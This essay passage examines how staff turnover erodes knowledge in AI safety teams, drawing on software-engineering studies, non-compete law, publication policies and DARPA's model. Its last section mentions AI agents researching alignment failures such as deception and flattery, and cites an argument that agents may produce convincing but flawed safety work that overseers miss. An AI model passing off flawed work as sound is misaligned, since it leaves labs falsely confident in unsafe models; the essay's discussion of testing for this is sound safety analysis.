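The truck factor is the smallest number of people whose loss would stall a project, for example because a truck hit them. People worried about this problem before the term existed. In 1994 an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology posted fictitious news to the mailing list for the programming language Python that its creator, Guido van Rossum, had died. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on van Rossum.

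*A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that calculates a project's truck factor from its record of changes. The program first works out who knows each file well enough to maintain it. Creating a file raises a person's score for it the most, each later change they make raises it a little, and changes by other people lower it. The program then removes whoever knows the most files, and repeats this until the remaining people can maintain fewer than half of the files. The truck factor is the number of people removed.

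Suppose a safety project has ten parts, such as datasets, training code and tests, and four people:

| Person | Parts they understand |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Ben | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Carla | 8, 9 |
| Dev | 10 |

If Ana leaves, the others still understand seven of the ten parts. If Ben leaves too, those remaining understand only three, so the truck factor is two. If Carla had learned parts 1 and 2, the team would still understand five parts without Ana and Ben. That is exactly half, so the truck factor would rise to three.

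At the departure rate estimated for OpenAI, 0.20 a year, each person has a 33% chance of leaving within two years. If they leave independently and the lab replaces nobody, Carla's extra knowledge cuts the chance that the team loses more than half of the project from about 13% to 8%. That knowledge doesn't help if all four leave together to start a company.

Of the 133 popular software projects in the 2016 study, 65% had a truck factor of one or two. The Linux operating system had a truck factor of 57. The result depends heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a tool for installing software, scored 250 when the count included its thousands of small installation recipes and two when it excluded them.

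The researchers also asked developers whether losing these people would cause trouble. Developers of 30 projects agreed at least partly and those of 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought someone else could take over. When asked what would soften the loss, they mentioned documentation most often (36 times), followed by an active community (15). These answers are opinions rather than measurements, but one project had already lost its only main author, and a developer there credited thorough documentation and colleagues willing to teach newcomers.

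A safety team could calculate its truck factor in an afternoon, but the calculation covers only knowledge tied to files. A researcher who can tell when a test is misleading, for example, may hardly have touched the code. A better check would be to have each person run a colleague's part of the project for a week while that colleague is away.

### What happens when the whole core team leaves

Two large studies have followed software projects that lost all their core developers. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) covers popular projects. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeats the study with many more projects, including much smaller ones.

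| | Popular projects | Wider range of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Projects studied | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Lost all core developers at least once | 16% | About 90% |
| Of those, later gained a new core developer | 41% | 27% |

The gap between 16% and 90% comes partly from how the studies counted departures. The 2019 study counted a developer as having left if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent one. A project that everyone abandoned on the same day would never count as having lost its core developers, which probably makes the survival rate look too high. Nourry and colleagues counted anyone who had made no changes for a year as having left, so their total may include many small projects that were finished.

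One new person was enough to revive the project in 86% of the rescues in the 2019 study and 96% of those in the larger one. Surviving projects also tended to be older and to have more contributors when the core team left. A safety project is therefore probably most at risk in its first years, before many people have worked on it.

Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 of the developers who had taken over. They had done so mainly because they used the software themselves, and their main difficulties were lack of time and getting permission to change the code. An outsider who depends on a frontier lab's safety tool can't take over this way, because the code and models are private. The lab has to choose a successor, and one good successor may be enough if the lab gives that person time, access and computing power.

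### How large the losses can be

Planning for an average departure can leave a team badly unprepared. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, Rigby and colleagues (2016) studied the web browser Chrome and a product of the telecommunications company Avaya with methods that banks use to estimate rare losses. They counted a file as abandoned when people who had left were responsible for at least 90% of it. At Avaya, an average of 209 files became abandoned for the first time each quarter, but the estimated average for the worst 5% of quarters was 797.

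The Avaya figures cover only eight quarters, so the estimate for the worst quarters is an extrapolation. But Nassif and Robillard, in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, found a similar pattern in eight open-source projects. Average losses in the worst quarters were between 1.9 and 11.4 times the overall average. In seven of the eight projects, at least a quarter of the abandoned files were still in the project two years later, and nobody had taken them over. Some of these files may have worked fine, in which case the loss did no harm until someone needed to change them.

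Rigby and colleagues also tested whether a program could recommend a successor for each abandoned file, based on who had worked on related files. It picked the right person 34% to 48% of the time, and having successors reduced the expected loss by up to 15%. Wilson (2021), in a review of the study, doubts that changes to files capture knowledge very accurately, but says he has no better measure.

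Most of the people who took over files had worked on the project for at least a year (81% at Avaya and 54% at Chrome). A fast-growing lab could have trouble finding successors with that much experience. Average elapsed tenure at OpenAI and Anthropic is only about a year, so many of the people available to take over will still be learning how things work.

### Whether newcomers or leavers do the damage

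In *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, Foucault, Palyart and colleagues (2015) studied whether turnover was related to bugs in five successful projects. Parts of the software where newcomers had been more active tended to need more bug fixes for their size, and the correlation was clear in three of the projects. The activity of people who had left did not correlate significantly with bug fixes.

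This correlation doesn't prove that newcomers caused the bugs. They may have worked on parts that were already difficult, and long-standing developers' activity was also correlated with bug fixes. An earlier study by Audris Mockus of a commercial project found the opposite pattern, with departures reducing quality and newcomers having no effect. Foucault and colleagues suggest that the company may not have given newcomers important changes to make. If that is right, a safety team can reduce the damage by starting newcomers on less critical work beside someone experienced, though it will wait longer for their full help.

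At any time, at least 80% of the developers in the five projects were newcomers or leavers, and the projects still succeeded. A small group stayed and provided continuity. Most of the longest-serving people had a financial reason to stay, because an employer paid them to work on the software or they sold their expertise in it. Only two of the 50 people the researchers looked up seemed to have no such reason. A lab may therefore get more from persuading two or three central people to stay than from reducing turnover across the whole team.

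Keeping someone at the company doesn't help a project if they no longer have time for it. Robillard (2021), in *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, interviewed 27 developers and managers at three software companies and found that an internal transfer could cause as much knowledge loss as a resignation. One developer described a team that had moved to another project and was too busy even to answer questions. When a frontier lab moves a safety researcher to product work, it could reserve a few hours of their week for the old project for perhaps six months. The new manager would have to agree to this.

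Reviewing each other's work can spread knowledge before anyone leaves. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) tests a system that sends code to experts who have time to check it and to colleagues who would learn from it. In simulations, the system reduced the number of files that only departing developers knew. The simulations assume that reviewing a file teaches someone enough to maintain it, which is doubtful if the reviewer only glances at it.

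A lab can easily compare the time it takes to train a backup with the time the backup would save. Suppose one person understands the training code, has a 20% chance of leaving in a year, and would take with them knowledge that needs six person-months to rebuild. The expected loss is 1.2 person-months a year. If a trained backup could prevent five-sixths of that loss, the lab could spend up to one person-month a year on training the backup and still break even. The six-month figure is invented, but a team can estimate its own from how long it took to recover from the last departure.

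### Publishing what the team has learned

A published paper remains available even if all its authors leave, their team closes and the company fails. Other labs can also continue or challenge the work, which they could not do with MIRI's private research.

DeepMind's tougher reviews and six-month embargo have made some papers harder to publish. The Financial Times reported the new rules in April 2025, citing seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan reports that the rules were meant to stop competitors from benefiting, and that work showing weaknesses in products or revealing valuable techniques was especially hard to publish.

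According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. This matters for safety because studies of how a model fails often make the company that built it look bad. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

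Public output may have started to fall before these rules. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, which covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities, finds some evidence of a general decline between 2023 and 2024, with the steepest drop at DeepMind. The data end in March 2025, so they can't show what the new rules did. They also depend on databases and keyword searches that may miss papers. DeepMind's move from pure research towards building Gemini could also explain the decline.

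Companies have reasons besides competition to keep research secret. A paper that explains how a lab detects attacks may help attackers avoid detection, and safety research can sometimes be used to make models more capable. A company can reasonably withhold such details, but neither reason applies to a result that is only embarrassing.

Delaying publication does much less damage to institutional memory than banning it permanently. At DeepMind's estimated departure rate of 0.12 a year, each author has about a 6% chance of leaving during a six-month embargo. A paper that is never published survives only as long as the company keeps it and someone there can find it. For work that is too sensitive to publish, a lab could write an internal report to the same standard as a paper, including the failed attempts that a journal would probably leave out. The main drawback is that this takes researchers'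 time, which a team under pressure to support the next release may not have.

### Making it harder to leave

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce almost all of them since the 19th century, and since 2024 its law has also covered agreements signed in other states. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so their researchers can usually join a competitor the day after they leave, as long as they don't take trade secrets.

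British courts enforce a non-compete if it is reasonable and protects a legitimate business interest. DeepMind, which is based in London, uses non-competes of up to a year, especially for people on important projects. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025), Google defends the practice as standard, while critics say it may push researchers abroad.

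Good evidence about the effects of non-competes comes from Michigan, which banned them in 1905 and apparently lifted the ban by accident when it repealed an old law in 1985. Because employers and inventors had not expected the change, *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) could compare Michigan's inventors with those in states that still didn't enforce the clauses. After the change, inventors in Michigan became less likely to switch employers. The effect was largest for people with narrow technical specialities or skills mainly useful to their current firm.

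Many safety researchers fit that description, so non-competes would probably keep some of them in their jobs for longer. But in *The Firm Strikes Back* (2011), Matt Marx found that engineers who had signed non-competes sometimes left their technical field when they changed jobs, to avoid being sued. If a safety researcher did the same, the old lab would lose them without another lab gaining their experience.

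Suppose a one-year non-compete reduced the departure rate from 0.20 to 0.15 per year. The chance of keeping a five-person team together for four years would rise only from 2% to 5%. Researchers would stay for 6.7 years on average and then sit out a year, losing about 13% of their careers in this work. The lower rate is invented, but a non-compete would need to reduce departures by a great deal to justify that much lost time.

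Ronald Gilson, a law professor, made the best-known case for free movement of staff in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999). Every employer would like to keep its own staff, but all of them benefit when people carry ideas between companies. He argued that California's law solved this problem by not letting any employer enforce a non-compete, and that this helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, where courts enforced them.

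Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, found some support for this. Computer industry workers changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California, and rates were similarly high elsewhere in the state. But there was no such difference in other industries, even though the law covers those too. Silicon Valley also had Stanford University, military contracts and a lot of venture capital, so it is hard to say how much of its success was due to the law.

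Even if Gilson is right about growth, free movement has mixed effects on safety. When a researcher changes labs, the new employer may learn a better way to monitor its models, but it may also learn how to make them more capable. A non-compete slows the spread of both kinds of knowledge. Someone who thinks the main danger is a race between companies might accept slower progress on safety to get slower progress on capabilities.

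Non-competes would especially harm people who leave in protest. Jan Leike joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI. With a one-year non-compete, he would have had to wait or work on something else. A researcher who knew this might stay and keep quiet, and the employer would have less reason to worry about losing safety staff by ignoring them.

Employers have also used money to discourage criticism. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI could cancel departing employees' vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms soon afterwards. Someone whose former employer supports them for a year during a non-compete may also be reluctant to speak, although the non-compete does not restrict speech in the same way.

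A lab could exempt researchers who go to a university, a non-profit or a government institute, or who formally raised a safety concern before resigning. The second exemption would be hard to apply because the lab and the researcher may disagree about why the researcher left, as happened after OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026. Paying people to stay through a planned handover would avoid that dispute and cost less than a year's salary for someone doing no work.

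### Moving the work out of the labs

If a project doesn't need a frontier lab's unreleased models every day, it could have a more permanent home somewhere else. None of the alternatives is better in every respect:

| | Stability | Pay | Computing power | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Depends on company priorities | Highest | Largest, but teams compete for it | Direct |
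| University | High for tenured professors, low for students and short-term staff | Much lower | Usually small | Rare |
| Non-profit | Depends on grants | Usually lower | Depends on grants and donations | By agreement with a lab |
| Government institute | Depends on political support | Limited by public budgets | Can include national supercomputers | By agreement with a lab |

University research groups already work with high turnover. Doctoral students typically leave after four to six years and postdoctoral researchers after two or three. The professor, who may stay for decades, remembers why the group tried something, and the students do most of the experiments. This arrangement works well for theory and for studies of small models, but less well when a project needs thousands of chips, since a typical academic in the survey described earlier could use about four at a time.

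A university doesn't guarantee stability either. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Nick Bostrom and others did early work on risks from AI, closed in April 2024 after almost 19 years. The institute said that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Its papers are still available, but its researchers had to find other employers.

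Non-profits can choose a problem and stay with it as long as they have funding. The FTX Future Fund had become a major source of money for AI safety, but it collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. A non-profit with several funders and a year's spending in reserve would be safer, though it couldn't use that reserve for current research.

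Government institutes have the authority to make agreements with several companies at once. The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models before their release, and it hosted Geoffrey Irving's work on debate outside the companies. But government institutes also face political risk. The first director of the US AI Safety Institute left in February 2025, and that June the new administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its priorities.

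Funding the researcher, as HHMI does in biology, could make the choice of institution less important. A safety researcher with five years of money and computing credits could take both to a new employer. But access to unreleased models would still end when the researcher left the lab, unless the lab had already agreed to continue it. Many projects may do best to keep the leader, the records and the theory outside the labs, and to run the experiments that need the latest models at one or more of them. This arrangement depends on a contract that the lab can't easily cancel when the results are inconvenient.

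### How DARPA works with short terms

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the US military, deliberately keeps its turnover high. Its programme managers come from universities, companies or the military, design a research programme and typically leave after three to five years. The agency wants people with fresh ideas, little time to waste and no career to protect inside the organisation.

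Programme managers set a goal, choose teams at universities and companies to do the research, check their progress and cut off funding when an approach fails. If a manager leaves halfway through, the teams still have their contracts, equipment and knowledge. The new manager also inherits written goals and tests that define success.

DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, was close to AI safety and funded research on systems that could explain their decisions to users. David Gunning designed the programme and Matt Turek later took it over, while research teams outside the agency continued the work. The programme ran for its planned four years, though one case can't show that nothing was lost in the handover.

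DARPA's programme managers, who choose new directions, serve short terms, but the agency also has longer-serving staff who know how the institution works. Bonvillian and Van Atta (2011), in *ARPA-E and DARPA*, describe experienced office directors and support staff who provide continuity while the programme managers change.

A frontier lab that copied only DARPA's short terms would lack the continuity that makes them workable. DARPA's research teams stay when a manager leaves, but at a lab the person who leaves is often the leader, the main researcher and the only one who understands the code. A lab could get closer to DARPA's system by fixing the project's budget for several years, writing down in advance what would count as success or failure, and making different people responsible for leading the project and preserving its knowledge.

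Nobody can be sure that DARPA's short terms are a reason for its success, because there is no version of the agency with permanent managers to compare it with. Its large and fairly steady budget from Congress could also explain that success. Short terms can also leave programmes unfinished. A manager who spends the first year designing a four-year programme and leaves after four years will miss the end of it, and a successor may prefer to start something new.

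### AI systems as record-keepers and researchers

An AI system with access to a team's papers, code, messages and experiment logs could answer many of a new researcher's questions. It could, for example, find the discussion where the team rejected a dataset, or list every training run that used a certain setting. This would help in the common case where someone wrote the answer down but nobody can find it.

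The system can't retrieve what nobody recorded, including tacit knowledge. It may also generate a plausible but made-up reason for a decision when the real one is missing, which could be worse than giving no answer. A lab could test this by mixing questions that the records answer with questions that only former members can answer. A good system should cite sources for the first group and indicate that it found no answer to the second. Staff would also have to accept that an AI system reads their messages, and some might respond by writing less down.

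AI agents that do research leave better records than people usually do. If an agent tries 40 training methods and 39 fail, the lab can save all 40 attempts. The company may replace the model behind the agent within a year, but the logs will still exist. Someone still has to work out which failures matter, though, and a log of every step can be too long for anyone to read.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested how well AI agents can do one kind of safety research. The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, without making the model much less capable. Their best methods significantly reduced the problems, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents had not trained for, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

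The study compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to design a method for the same tests. The agents' best methods did better. The comparison was unequal, since the researchers had only one attempt to get their method right and eight hours is a short time for research. But giving the agents human ideas as a starting point didn't improve their results. For this kind of task, a lab might lose little if the researcher who had the ideas left.

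However, all ten problems already had public tests. People had decided what counts as deception and how to measure it, so the tests contained much of the necessary judgement before the agents started. A team that is still working out what to measure can't hand over its work this way.

Agents did much worse in an independent study that gave them less clearly defined work. For *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and those authors may have preferred their own approach, but they also knew the questions better than anyone else.

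*Automated alignment is harder than you think* explains why such failures could be dangerous in safety research. Even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone may produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, which would leave the lab confident in an unsafe model. Turnover makes this more likely, because the people best able to spot a mistake may have left.

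Agents could also help by finishing projects sooner. At a departure rate of 0.20, a team of five has about a 2% chance of staying together for four years but a 37% chance of staying together for one. If agents did the routine engineering and cut a four-year project to one year, the lab would have far fewer handovers. Faster engineering would not help when a project takes years because people are still trying to understand the problem.

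Neither the Anthropic study nor the one by Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent could take over a half-finished project from a departing researcher. A lab could test this with a project it has already completed. It would give the records as they stood halfway through to three groups: new researchers working alone, new researchers with an AI assistant, and agents working without people. The original team could measure how long each group took to reproduce the main result and count how many known dead ends it tried again. They could also plant an error in the records and check who noticed it.
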